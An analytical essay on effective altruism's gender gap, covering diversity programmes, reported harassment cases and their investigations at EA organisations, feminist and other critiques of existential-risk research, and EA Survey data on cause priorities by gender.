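About 60 people discussed the gender gap at an EA conference in Rotterdam in 2023. *Bridging EA's Gender Gap* lists their proposals, which included different outreach, more women in visible positions and a friendlier atmosphere. They also suggested changing some features of EA thought. This last change would matter most if the movement's ideas are what put women off, but most programmes have tried the other remedies.

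Impact Academy ran a course called Future Academy for people with little or moderate knowledge of EA and longtermism, and 56 per cent of participants were women. Organisers can evidently find interested women if they look outside the existing network, but the figure doesn't show how many stayed involved afterwards.

EA Sweden adopted a diversity strategy in 2023, with meetups for women and non-binary people, more publicity for women's work and guidelines for speakers. Women and non-binary people made up 64 per cent of that year's newcomers, which the group took as a sign that its efforts were helping. But it drew up the strategy during the same year, so some of the newcomers may have arrived before the strategy could have had any effect.

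Women and non-binary people still made up only 38 per cent of the Swedish community. Of these, 62 per cent felt strongly welcome and comfortable at events, compared with 89 per cent of men. Most of the Swedish figures come from a survey of 73 people, so they are rough, but the 27-point gap is too large for chance alone to explain.

WANBAM began in 2019 and later became Magnify Mentoring. It pairs people with experienced mentors for six months of monthly meetings, and it matched more than 300 women, non-binary and trans people in about its first two years. By July 2025 it had over 250 mentors and was also running a round for people of any gender from other under-represented groups. Open Philanthropy's *Magnify Mentoring general support* records a grant of $320,000 over two years. Another programme, Athena, has offered research mentoring to women in AI alignment since 2024.

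When asked whether they would recommend the scheme, mentees in the 2021 round gave it an average of 9.3 out of 10. But this average includes only people who filled in a form at the end, and nobody has compared mentees with similar people who had no mentor. Ambitious women who seek out a mentor might well have stayed in the movement and found good jobs anyway.

Athey and Palikot (2022) show how to avoid this problem. They studied two programmes that help women in Poland move into technology jobs, one based on mentoring and the other on building a portfolio of work. Both had more applicants than places, so the researchers chose at random whom to admit and compared how many of the women admitted and the women turned away found a job in the industry. Magnify also turns some applicants away. If it chose at random among the applicants it considered suitable, it could find out whether mentoring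 keeps more women in the field.

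## What has reporting since 2023 shown about the treatment of women?

Since 2023, women in effective altruism and in the overlapping AI scene around San Francisco have accused men there of misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Outside investigators examined two cases at the movement's central organisations and made findings against the men involved in both. Most of the other accusations rest on what women told journalists, and some of the men deny them. Nobody has measured whether women fare worse in effective altruism than in similar communities.

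### TIME and Bloomberg

In February 2023, TIME reported that seven women connected to EA had described harassment, coercion or sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Much of the alleged misconduct took place in the San Francisco Bay Area, but the women also described incidents in three other states and abroad.

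Many of the women asked for anonymity because a few people and organisations control the most sought-after jobs in EA. TIME checked their accounts against documents from the time and spoke to others involved and to people the women had told soon afterwards. Those checks make it unlikely that a woman invented her story years later. But people who heard about an incident afterwards can't confirm what happened in private, so these accounts remain allegations unless an investigation or an admission has backed them up.

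The women partly blamed EA's male majority, the way its members work, live and date together, and the popularity of polyamory (having several partners with everyone's consent). They also pointed to EA's overlap with the rationalists, a community that grew up around LessWrong and tries to improve its members' reasoning.

One dispute concerned a shared house in San Francisco where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. Two women made accusations against a man who helped run the house. He denied them and later stepped down. In a shared document where the residents discussed what to do, one wrote that perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, so the chance of living with someone who had done something horrible was between 27 and 96 per cent.

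The arithmetic is right for about 31 housemates picked at random, since 1 − 0.99³¹ is roughly 0.27 and 1 − 0.9³¹ is roughly 0.96. But the residents had to decide about one man, and they had specific reports about him. The calculation left out how believable those reports were, which mostly determined how likely he was to have done something.

Bloomberg followed in March 2023 with a feature on the Bay Area's rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Eight women at different levels of the community spoke to its reporter, and five women said that men there had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. These numbers can't be added to TIME's seven because two AI researchers, Keerthana Gopalakrishnan and Sonia Joseph, appear in both articles, and some of the anonymous women may too.

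Bloomberg also reported that one woman said she lost job offers and speaking invitations after confronting a prominent AI researcher about sexual abuse. Others in the community told her that such allegations held back AI safety. When another woman asked about rumours of misconduct by male leaders, her peers dismissed it as minor compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse.

The feature also described how the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, mishandled accusations of abuse. In 2018, two people accused a man who volunteered and worked for the centre of abusing them. A committee at the centre circulated a summary of its investigation into earlier claims against him. The summary largely cleared him and called him an ally. After an outcry, the centre apologised for its "terribly inadequate" response, disbanded the committee and banned him from its events.

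Some members of these communities objected that Bloomberg gave few dates, which made old cases look current, and that organisers had since banned several of the men. Others replied that the community had taken the woman's side in these cases, so she risked less by letting a journalist include identifying details. Women who had faced retaliation had the most reason to keep such details out. If so, the bans in the identifiable cases are weak evidence of what happened in the others.

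### The inquiries at Effective Ventures

One woman in TIME's article described inappropriate sexual behaviour by an influential figure when she travelled to Britain for a job interview. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher and trustee of Effective Ventures UK, part of the organisation that then housed CEA, wrote that he was the man. He said that he had made significant mistakes, and that on four other occasions he had expressed attraction to someone in a way he regretted.

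He disputed some of the context, saying that he had seen the woman as a friend and had played no part in the decision about the job. But he accepted that he had ignored the power he had from being older and better connected, and that this power made it unreasonable to expect her to be honest about her discomfort.

Cotton-Barratt resigned from the board of Effective Ventures UK on 11 February 2023. Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues, writing as the board, then announced an outside investigation. The woman had reported the incident in 2021 to Julia Wise, CEA's community liaison. Wise spoke to Cotton-Barratt and some of his colleagues but didn't tell the full board, which he had joined the year before. When a reader asked whether anything more would have happened without TIME's article, Wise replied that she hoped so but might not have seen the need.

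The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills carried out the investigation, and the Effective Ventures boards in Britain and the United States published their conclusions in 2024. They found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that this had upset several of them. Some of it happened after Wise had told him that such behaviour was inappropriate. In at least one case he kept making unwanted contact after he was asked to stop.

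The boards called this sexual misconduct. They banned him from their events, offices and jobs for two years from his resignation, and required him to take training before returning. He accepted the findings as broadly accurate and called his actions wrong and harmful, though he said the finding about continued contact confused him.

The boards left out much of the evidence to protect the women's anonymity, so they advised readers to give their conclusions less weight. The investigators interviewed several women, but only ones Wise already knew about. They would have missed any others unless the documents mentioned them.

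The boards also criticised CEA's Community Health team, to which Wise belonged. Wise was friends with Cotton-Barratt, and the team had no formal rule requiring her to pass the case to someone else. It also had no policy on when to inform the boards, and few people checked her decisions. The boards found no clear evidence that the friendship had unduly biased her and decided against disciplinary action. Wise apologised and said she wished she had asked the women for permission to consult a colleague or hand over the case.

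Since the team's own review, more than one person sees most cases, and staff more readily hand over cases involving friends. The team was also building a system to detect when different caseworkers receive complaints about the same man. The team's powers are still limited. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community*, it can talk to someone about their behaviour, keep them out of CEA's events, inform other organisations or, very rarely, issue a public warning.

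The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, began investigating Effective Ventures UK in December 2022 because of its ties to FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange that had helped to fund it. *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the Commission's report, also covers the misconduct case. It reports that the trustees' investigation found an isolated serious incident and no similar wider problems within the charity, although the charity needed clearer procedures.

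This is weak evidence about EA as a whole. The Commission may have relied on the law firm's investigation, which covered one man's behaviour and one team's response and so was unlikely to find other offenders. The boards also found several occasions, which is hard to reconcile with "isolated" unless the Commission counted only the incident that the trustees had reported to it.

### The 2026 case at CEA

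In February 2026, Frances Lorenz, who had worked on CEA's main conferences for three years, published *CEA's response to sexual harassment*. She wrote that in November 2024 a colleague had circulated a document about her containing speculation about her mental health and a sexualised description of an assault she had suffered outside work.

Riley sent the document to five people, including the chief executive and HR. By the end of the case, at least 11 of CEA's roughly 50 employees had received it. Lorenz found out only because one of them told her informally. For about nine months the managers who had read it took no steps to protect her, and in August 2025 she complained to CEA's legal team.

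CEA's own lawyers conducted the interviews for the first investigation, and an outside lawyer decided that the incident met the definition of harassment. CEA told Lorenz in October 2025 that it would issue a no-contact order, train managers and update its policies. But Riley kept his job, and the two would still share an office and be invited to the same events. Lorenz resigned and appealed to the board.

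The board appointed a second outside investigator, who found that Riley's conduct was sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act 2010. Under that law, unwanted sexual conduct can be harassment because of either its purpose or its effect, so the finding didn't require proof that Riley meant to harm her. The investigator also found that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harassment. CEA had told him its staff were unusually open with their managers, but he did not accept this as a mitigating factor.

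After the appeal, CEA began a process that led to Riley's resignation, hired an experienced HR manager and introduced a policy on personal and professional relationships. Its chief executive sent Lorenz a written apology. In return for compensation, Lorenz agreed not to bring legal claims, and CEA paid for a lawyer to advise her. The settlement has no confidentiality clause, so she was free to publish.

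The chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) replied under her post, apologising again and admitting that CEA, himself included, had made serious mistakes. He explained that Riley had submitted the document to complain about a colleague, and that managers had concentrated on handling that complaint confidentially. He said they had failed to recognise that what Riley had written about Lorenz was itself harmful, and that CEA should have investigated without waiting for her to complain.

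Lorenz was not convinced. She replied that a document shared with five people at the start was hardly a confidential complaint, and that if CEA's process had worked as intended, she would never have known there was anything to report. She also asked why CEA had treated Riley so differently after the appeal, when the only changes she knew of were her plan to write publicly and a senior man's intervention on her behalf. The chief executive had said that legal limits would prevent him from answering many questions.

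Both outside investigations found harassment, and CEA's chief executive replied that the document's content was inappropriate and excessive. One reader defended CEA's handling as normal HR practice and suggested that the document might not have been as bad as Lorenz described. Lorenz has seen only a summary of it and heard parts read aloud.

CEA's 2024 reforms mostly covered its Community Health team, which deals with complaints from the wider movement. Lorenz had contacted that team early on, but as she understands it, CEA told the team to leave the matter to HR. So her case shows that the new procedures left a gap, not that they failed.

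Lorenz has since taken the issue beyond CEA. In October 2026 she announced in *Discrimination in AI safety* (Lorenz, 2026) that she and two colleagues were collecting confidential reports of harassment and discrimination across the field. They plan to ask funders, including Coefficient Giving, to make grants conditional on minimum standards for preventing and handling harassment. The reports could show how complaints go wrong, but not how common harassment is, because people volunteer them.

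### Is this a problem with EA?

People disagree about whose misconduct should be attributed to EA. Wise told TIME that some of the accused had attended one event years earlier and were barely involved. She asked how anyone could separate a problem with the community from a problem with the Bay Area. CEA's Community Health team said one man in the article appeared to be a former rationalist who had become a critic of EA and had been banned from its events almost five years before.

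That defence doesn't apply to the two cases with formal findings. Cotton-Barratt was on the board of Effective Ventures UK, and both Lorenz and Riley worked for CEA. The claim about blind spots also depends less on whether a man counts as an effective altruist than on whether the women he drives away would have worked on existential risk. An AI researcher who spoke to TIME and writes as Lucretia says she loves parts of EA and blames Silicon Valley's culture for much of what happened to her, but she says the experience damaged her career in AI alignment.

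A harder problem is interpreting the number of complaints without comparable figures from, say, graduate schools or technology start-ups. Wise had received about 20 complaints a year over seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. More than 6,000 people attended EA's main conferences in 2022, so the rate would be about one complaint a year for every 300 attendees, or one for every 1,500 people in a movement of 30,000.

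Critics answer that women under-report harassment, and that many who experienced it have already left. Both are probably true, but they are also true in other communities. Under-reporting would make EA look better than other communities only if women in EA report less often than women outside it. They might, because a few organisations control so many of its jobs.

Another reply is that people who set out to do the most good should not be content with average behaviour. That is a good reason for EA to fix its failures however its record compares with the average, but it isn't evidence about whether EA's male majority is one of the causes.

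A male majority could raise the risk to each woman even if men in EA behave no worse than other men. Suppose one man in ten makes one unwelcome advance to a woman in a given year. In a group of 50 men and 50 women, there would be five advances, or one for every ten women. In a group of 70 men and 30 women, there would be seven, or about one for every four women, which is more than double the rate. This assumes that having fewer women around doesn't reduce the number of advances, which nobody has checked in EA.

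Polyamory alone is a poor explanation for the reported mistreatment of women. Many people, including many women, are happy in polyamorous relationships, as TIME acknowledged, and there are no current data on how common they are in EA. Several women told the magazine that men with influence over careers had used the norm of polyamory to press younger women into relationships they didn't want. Polyamory can also mean more people making advances if those in relationships keep looking for new partners, but single people look for partners too, and a settled polyamorous group that isn't looking adds no such risk. The misuse of influence is a more direct cause, and the CEA case had nothing to do with polyamory.

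People have also defended EA's habit of frank discussion, fearing that complaints will suppress it. Cotton-Barratt wrote that he had been experimenting with unusually direct conversation when he made his mistakes, and that he had assumed people would tell him if they felt uncomfortable. Responding to the general worry about losing frankness, Lorenz wrote that her own team at CEA talked openly about feelings and problems at work and that, to her knowledge, nobody on it harassed anyone.

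Some readers who commented on Zabel and colleagues' statement argued that the community's response had been too weak, but two women thought it had gone too far. One called parts of the reaction abusive and said she might leave EA. The other wrote that she would no longer report anything to the Community Health team, and that disproportionate reactions discourage openness. Women may keep quiet if they expect either no action or more action than they want.

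### From mistreatment to lost criticism

Mistreatment could cause blind spots if women leave or keep quiet, or colleagues discount what they say, and as a result the field loses good criticism that nobody else was making.

TIME's best example of women's concerns being discounted is the response to Gopalakrishnan. In November 2022 she wrote on the EA Forum that the movement's culture was hostile to women and that men controlled most of its funding and opportunities. One commenter called her post "bigoted" against polyamorous people. Another said it would "pollute the epistemic environment", meaning it would make it harder for the community to reason well. Gopalakrishnan took the post down.

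The second commenter may have worried that a broad accusation with few details would spread false beliefs. But readers who treat a complaint as a threat to good reasoning have a motive to discourage it before they know whether it is true. They then lose the information they would need to find out, and other women learn to expect the same reaction if they speak up. Alongside the hostile comments, CEA's Community Health team saw quite a few supportive ones, and it contacted Gopalakrishnan to offer help. Bloomberg, however, reported that readers had strongly downvoted the post.

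There is also evidence that women leave particular workplaces and social circles. Lorenz resigned from CEA, and Lucretia found a research community in another city where she says harassment is far less common. Both still work in the field, Lorenz in AI safety and Lucretia as an AI researcher, so the field as a whole lost less than the workplaces and circles they left. The EA Survey can't show how common such departures are because it misses most people who have left.

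It is less clear that the field lost people who disagreed with its priorities. Lorenz writes that she still likes EA's core ideas and consults its charity evaluators before she donates. Her complaint is about sexism and how managers responded to it. A movement could treat women like her much better, and keep all of them, without changing how it ranks risks.

Lucretia suggests a more direct connection, fearing that men who minimise women's suffering could bring the same attitude to ethical decisions about AI systems. This is possible, but someone who is careless about harm to a colleague can still take harm to strangers seriously, and she doesn't give an example of a decision that went wrong in this way.

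Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of CEA, spoke more directly about priorities in an interview with Bloomberg. She said she had never been clear how people could tell that their work was making AI safer. By her account, when high-status people called AI risk vital, others deferred to them because agreeing was a way to belong. If she is right, some of the agreement about AI risk reflects social pressure. But that pressure would affect men as well as women, and would exist even without harassment.

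The reporting supports concern about exclusion but does not show that exclusion changed any research conclusion. To show that, someone would need to find a woman who dropped a particular criticism after being mistreated or ignored, and establish that the criticism would have altered a risk estimate or a grant. TIME, Bloomberg and Lorenz describe no such case, but they were investigating harassment rather than risk estimates and could easily have missed one.

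## Which risks and futures do critics say the field overlooks?

Critics say existential-risk researchers neglect harms that fall mainly on women, the social weaknesses that turn a shock into a disaster, slow crises such as climate change, and futures without digital minds or space colonies. Few critics give gender as the main cause. They more often blame the field's moral philosophy, its researchers' academic training or its donors' outlook. People in the field have published on most of these subjects but given them less money and attention than AI.

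### Cremer and Kemp's argument

Cremer and Kemp make the fullest version of this criticism. Both worked in the field when they first released their paper in 2021, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Some critics call the field's founding approach "techno-utopian" and say it combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, whoever has it. Strong longtermists think that in some situations we should choose whatever will have the best effects on the far future.

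The critics start with the definition of existential risk, which they say already contains these values. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who first defined the term, counted it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reached "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. If people lived sustainably and equally for the next billion years without much new technology, his definition would put that in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

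Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe more neutrally, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and leaves open what that potential is. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "long reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell which events would destroy our potential without some idea of what it is. They accept that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, so their objection matters most for outcomes that people would survive. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, but it is unclear why someone who mainly values freedom or equality should agree.

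Cremer and Kemp then argue that few people hold these values. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of views that judge actions by their results. Total utilitarians must be an even smaller group. For transhumanism, they cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were male.

That survey is weak evidence about existential-risk research. It is almost 20 years old and covers members of a transhumanist association, many of whom may never have studied existential risk. It also can't show whether being male makes people more likely to want a transhumanist future or men were just more likely to hear about the association.

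Gender is a small part of Cremer and Kemp's case. They list it among nine ways the field's members resemble each other, along with income, class, ideology, age, ethnicity, nationality, religion and professional background. They single out professional background because moral philosophers from one tradition dominate the field's highest levels. By their reasoning, a man from disaster research might broaden the field more than another woman from Oxford philosophy.

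Finally, Cremer and Kemp argue that relying on one narrow group is dangerous when nobody knows which moral theory is right. An attempt to prevent one catastrophe can cause another, a danger they call response risk. Bostrom, for instance, has considered how to protect a world where a few individuals could destroy civilisation. One option is for everybody to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which officials would monitor. Someone who cares most about the far future might accept this, while someone who fears dictatorship might consider the tags more dangerous than the threat they are meant to prevent. Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of researchers to study such proposals and ordinary citizens to judge them.

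One reply is that an unrepresentative field is a sensible division of labour, because every worldview does best, by its own standards, when it has the most influence over the areas it cares about most. If one friend cares about food and another about music, both will be happier if the food lover picks the restaurant and the music lover picks the concert than if they compromise on each. Longtermists care unusually strongly about a very small field, while people with other values run nearly everything else.

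This works only if a group's decisions mostly affect its own area, but compulsory surveillance would affect everyone. Defenders can answer that researchers only advise, and that other groups will be heard before any government acts. Cremer and Kemp are less reassured, because think tanks already pass the field's advice to the British government. The reply also does not excuse a field that keeps out women who share its values.

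Longtermists also object that a vote among living people leaves out everyone not yet born. But how much weight future people deserve is one of the questions in dispute, so this objection can't settle who should decide.

### The 2023 statement on pluralism

In May 2023 researchers met for a workshop organised by the same two institutes, and 18 people then signed a call for more variety in the field. Futerman and colleagues (2023), in *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, gave four reasons:

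- The evidence about many risks is so thin that researchers should hedge their bets by working from several different sets of assumptions.
- Disagreement can produce ideas that nobody would have had alone.
- Preventing catastrophes takes political support, which is easier to get from a broad coalition.
- Nobody can be sure which ethical view is correct.

These critics want more work from neglected disciplines such as anthropology, archaeology and peace studies, and want more people than a few funders to decide which research gets support. They mention gender once, in a list of six kinds of diversity they say the field needs more of. They also admit that pluralism would take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder to agree quickly on priorities.

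One reader complained that the statement was too vague and should have specified which ideas deserve more attention and which don't. Others objected that its authors wanted a mix of identities rather than opinions. The first reason supports a variety of methods, but it supports recruiting women in particular only if they would bring methods or assumptions that the men lack.

### The AI ethics critics

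AI ethics researchers put more weight on who the members are. According to Bristow and colleagues, these researchers argue that people in AI safety are too alike to appreciate how important and urgent social harms are, and that they mistake priorities shaped by their own experience for impartial ones. The critics don't try to separate the effect of being male from the effects of class or education.

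Bristow and colleagues present this as one side of a caricatured debate and don't endorse it. They also report the reply from AI safety that fixing biased systems while ignoring uncontrollable AI is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. That is a good reply if uncontrollable AI is likely enough, but a different group of people might have judged it less likely.

Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the term TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces their argument that these ideas have made artificial general intelligence (AGI) a dominant goal in AI. According to the abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, the ideas behind that goal come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement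 of the twentieth century. Gebru and Torres say that many of that movement's prejudices remain, and sexism is one of the five they name.

An idea's history doesn't show whether it is true, but Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on their claims about eugenics. They say engineers can test a system built for a particular use, but can't properly test "AGI" for safety because nobody has defined what it is supposed to do.

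Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that the label lumps together people who disagree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying AI will lead to deaths. An effective altruist can also worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other planets. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, mainly how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

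Brennan nevertheless concedes to the critics that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share several assumptions, such as that human minds aren't special and that our descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan says many people in Silicon Valley don't notice that these assumptions are controversial, because they mostly talk to people who share them. Assumptions like that could well cause blind spots. But Brennan's explanation is about whom people talk to, and a woman from the same social circle might take the same things for granted.

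### Feminist critics

Carol Adams, Alice Crary and Lori Gruen edited *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, a 2023 collection of essays on effective altruism and the obvious place to look for an argument based on gender. However, Weltman finds in a review that 11 of its 17 chapters are about animals, and that only two chapters and the coda discuss longtermism.

Adams's own chapter deals most directly with gender. It criticises effective altruism using care ethics, a feminist approach that starts from relationships and people's dependence on each other. Weltman reports that Adams finds a "rational economic man" central to the movement's outlook, and also describes harm by sexual harassers within it. If Adams is right, the field reasons in a way that leaves out care, which could distort its view of any risk. But both women and men can adopt or reject this way of reasoning, so the number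 of women in the field is a poor measure of the problem.

It is also unclear how far the two approaches conflict. Broi's *Effective Altruism and Care Ethics* concludes that they are largely compatible and may even complement each other. Weltman thinks many of the book's objections are important, but complains that most chapters barely engage with what effective altruists have written.

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) objects to longtermism's method of adding up well-being from an abstract and impartial point of view. She argues that you can't understand the injustices that feminist and anti-racist movements protest against without knowing the history of the institutions that cause them. She says her objections are "not at base about" the fact that a group of white men at an elite university invented longtermism, and her argument implies that a woman who used the same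 method would miss the same injustices.

Longtermists usually think that creating an extra happy person makes the world better, while many other people think it makes the world neither better nor worse. Alex McLaughlin wrote in *Visionaries and Crackpots, Maniacs and Saints* that the longtermist position seems to moralise choices about having children in a way that conflicts with feminism.

Chappell, in *The No Duty → No Good Fallacy*, responded that something can be good without being a duty, as giving a kidney to a stranger is, and that pregnancy is at least as demanding on a woman's body. McLaughlin replied that the worry was never about a duty. Moral views about childbearing have helped keep women subordinate, so McLaughlin thinks it is risky to promote a view of society's priorities under which people are taught that having children is morally good. Chappell accepts that longtermists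 should want people to see having children as good, but thinks each person should remain free to choose.

Having more women in the field might plausibly change what it discusses here, because women would bear most of the burden if the idea led to social pressure. IEET's *Are Children the Future* notes that critics have already blamed longtermists for the anti-feminist campaign for larger families that Elon Musk and others promote. It proposes a progressive alternative that starts from longtermist premises. McLaughlin, though, doesn't claim that longtermists hold their view because most of them are men.

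### Has the field neglected these subjects?

The table lists the main alleged blind spots and whether the critics attribute them to gender.

| Alleged blind spot | Who alleges it | Is gender the stated cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms from AI, including those that fall mainly on women | AI ethics researchers, according to Bristow and colleagues | Partly, along with race, class and education |
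| Social vulnerability | Cremer and Kemp | No, they blame outdated methods |
| Slow or compounding crises | Cremer and Kemp; Crary | No, they blame the focus on extinction |
| Futures other than digital minds and space settlement | Cremer and Kemp; Gebru and Torres | Only in part, as they mainly blame the ideology |

AI-generated sexual images made without the consent of the person shown mainly harm women. Bristow and colleagues don't single out these images in their summary, but the images fit the general charge that AI safety neglects harm already happening to particular groups.

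The field has paid some attention to such images. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, also signed a February 2024 letter called *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, though one letter doesn't amount to a research programme. Existential-risk researchers can fairly say that fake images don't threaten human survival. AI safety researchers have a weaker excuse, because their stated aim is to prevent serious harm from advanced AI.

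AI safety researchers could still leave the subject to AI ethics if that field gets enough money and attention to deal with it, but the two sides disagree about whether it does. Bristow and colleagues also report, citing sources that include the 2023 Rolling Stone article *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI*, that people in AI safety have dismissed AI ethics concerns as less "existentially serious". Dismissing a problem that someone has raised is closer to a blind spot than a division of labour would be. But the safety researchers may have dismissed these concerns because of their subject, and might have told a man the same thing.

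**Social vulnerability.** Cremer and Kemp say the field studies hazards, such as an eruption or a virus, but pays too little attention to what makes people vulnerable to them. A medium-sized volcanic eruption could cause a global disaster if it hit critical infrastructure and set off further failures. A researcher who looks only for eruptions large enough to kill most people directly would miss this risk. Similarly, a pandemic modeller who forgets that many nurses have children at home would miss a source of vulnerability.

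Some researchers had already made this point. In 2018, Liu, Lauta and Maas proposed studying vulnerability and exposure as well as hazards, and Avin and colleagues classified catastrophes partly by which critical systems they would damage. Cremer and Kemp complain that few people paid attention. By May 2021, Liu, Lauta and Maas's paper had 24 citations, while two of Bostrom's papers defining existential risk had a combined 1,046.

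The comparison exaggerates the difference because Bostrom's papers, published in 2002 and 2013, had much longer to collect citations. Each of them averaged about 38 citations per year since publication, and the newer paper averaged about nine. Researchers also cite a field's founding papers just to define its terms. The remaining gap of about four to one suggests that researchers in the field paid less attention to vulnerability but did not overlook it.

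Cremer and Kemp say the better methods come from climate science and disaster research. They don't argue that women were more likely to use these methods, so hiring from those disciplines would be a more direct remedy than hiring more women.

**Slow or compounding crises.** Climate change could make other disasters more likely or more damaging, so Cremer and Kemp think researchers ask the wrong question when they ask whether it could kill everyone by itself. For example, if warming raised the chance of a war that ended civilisation from 5 to 6 per cent, it would add about as much risk as a separate hazard with a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation.

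They also describe how two disasters can combine. Governments might one day cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a nuclear war then stopped the spraying for long enough, temperatures would rise rapidly and the survivors would face a second catastrophe.

Crary objects on moral grounds that longtermists treat climate change as less urgent because it would probably leave some people alive, even though it is already killing and displacing many. She particularly criticizes the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill, whose best guess is that some people would survive even 15 degrees of warming.

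The field has discussed climate change. Ord estimates a one in 1,000 chance that it will cause extinction, according to Brennan, and he also treats it as a factor that makes other risks worse. In 2021, Beard and colleagues published an assessment of its contribution to global catastrophic risk. But the field gives climate change low priority, and the money has gone to other work. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks, according to Cremer and Kemp. Some of the AI money was for risks that are not existential.

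Whether that ranking is a mistake depends partly on how dangerous AI is. Brennan argues that longtermism should make people care more about climate change, because most of its victims have not been born yet. Longtermists rank climate change below AI because they think AI is more likely to cause extinction. Even if they are right, Crary could object that they give too little weight to people who are suffering now.

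The field's best-known authors often imagine a future of digital minds and space settlement. Bostrom estimated that civilisations in our part of the universe could run 10³⁸ simulated conscious beings per century. Cremer and Kemp say that Ord's book gives a lot of space to transhumanist expansion, although his definition doesn't require it. Brennan, who defends these thinkers, agrees that they usually have a concrete picture of settling the stars and creating nonhuman minds.

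This picture of the future matters most when someone relies on tiny changes in risk. Bostrom considered a 1 per cent chance of 10⁵⁴ future people, which is 10⁵² people in expectation (the number multiplied by its probability). Lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then save 10³² lives in expectation. But if humanity stays on Earth, a low estimate is that 10¹⁶ people could still be born, and the same reduction in risk would save one ten-thousandth of a life in expectation.

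A larger reduction in extinction risk, such as a full percentage point, would save 10¹⁴ lives in expectation even if nobody ever left Earth. That is more than 10,000 times the present population. A longtermist who thinks such a reduction is possible can therefore prioritize preventing extinction without caring about digital minds or space settlement.

The critics' charge of neglect is strongest for futures that people would survive, such as the billion years of sustainable life that would be a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. But someone who has considered that future and prefers a more technological one has different values from the critics rather than a blind spot. The 2007 survey gives some reason to think those values may appeal more to men, but women outside the association weren't asked what future they would like.

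### Is fear of AI catastrophe peculiar to this group?

Some critics make the opposite charge, that the field worries about an AI catastrophe that hardly anyone else takes seriously. By late 2026 the worry had spread well beyond effective altruism. Qiushi (November 2026), the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Claims Journal (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* that Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other non-profits had sued the leading AI companies to block further development of the most advanced systems.

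UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, November 2026). His call covers AI risks in general, so it is weaker evidence of concern about extinction than the Qiushi essay.

These people and organisations didn't all reach their views independently. Cremer and Kemp had already cited the use of the term "existential risk" in a 2021 Guterres report as a sign of the field's growing influence. The lawsuit relies partly on warnings from the heads of AI companies. The wider concern is therefore only limited evidence that the danger is real, but it shows that people far from the field's social circle can find the argument convincing.

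It is less informative about gender, because men might still find the argument more convincing than women do, whether they work for a Chinese journal or an Oxford institute. Surveys that compare men and women are a better way to find out.

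## Do men and women within effective altruism set different priorities?

Men in effective altruism favour longtermist over near-term causes somewhat more than women do, but priorities differ more by level of engagement than by gender. Much of the gender difference seems to come from women rating near-term causes higher, rather than dismissing existential risks. The evidence comes from four waves of the EA Survey, whose respondents chose to take part, and two smaller sets of figures from AI safety.

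### The 2022 survey

In late 2022, about 3,000 people rated a list of causes from 1 (no resources) to 5 (top priority). Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, gave each person a single score by averaging their ratings for AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, then subtracting their average rating for global poverty and mental health.

Someone whose ratings average 4 for the existential risks and 3 for the near-term causes therefore scores +1. If that person raised their rating of mental health by two points, their near-term average would rise to 4 and their score would fall to 0, even though their view of existential risk had not changed.

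Elsey and Moss then used regression to estimate how scores varied with seven characteristics at once: age, year of joining, being white, being a man, being a student, living in the United States and being highly engaged in EA. The coefficient for being a man is the predicted difference in score between a man and someone who isn't a man but matches him on the other six characteristics. A coefficient of 0.2 would mean that the man scores a fifth of a point higher.

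The coefficient for being a man doesn't show that being a man causes the difference, because the model doesn't adjust for field of study, income or politics. If more men than women in EA studied computer science, and computer scientists worry more about AI, the coefficient would include some of the effect of the degree.

In 2022, men favoured longtermist causes more than otherwise similar people did. Being white, younger or highly engaged also predicted a stronger preference for these causes, and engagement tended to have the largest effect. Elsey and Moss plot the coefficients and describe the gender result only in words, so its direction is clearer than its size.

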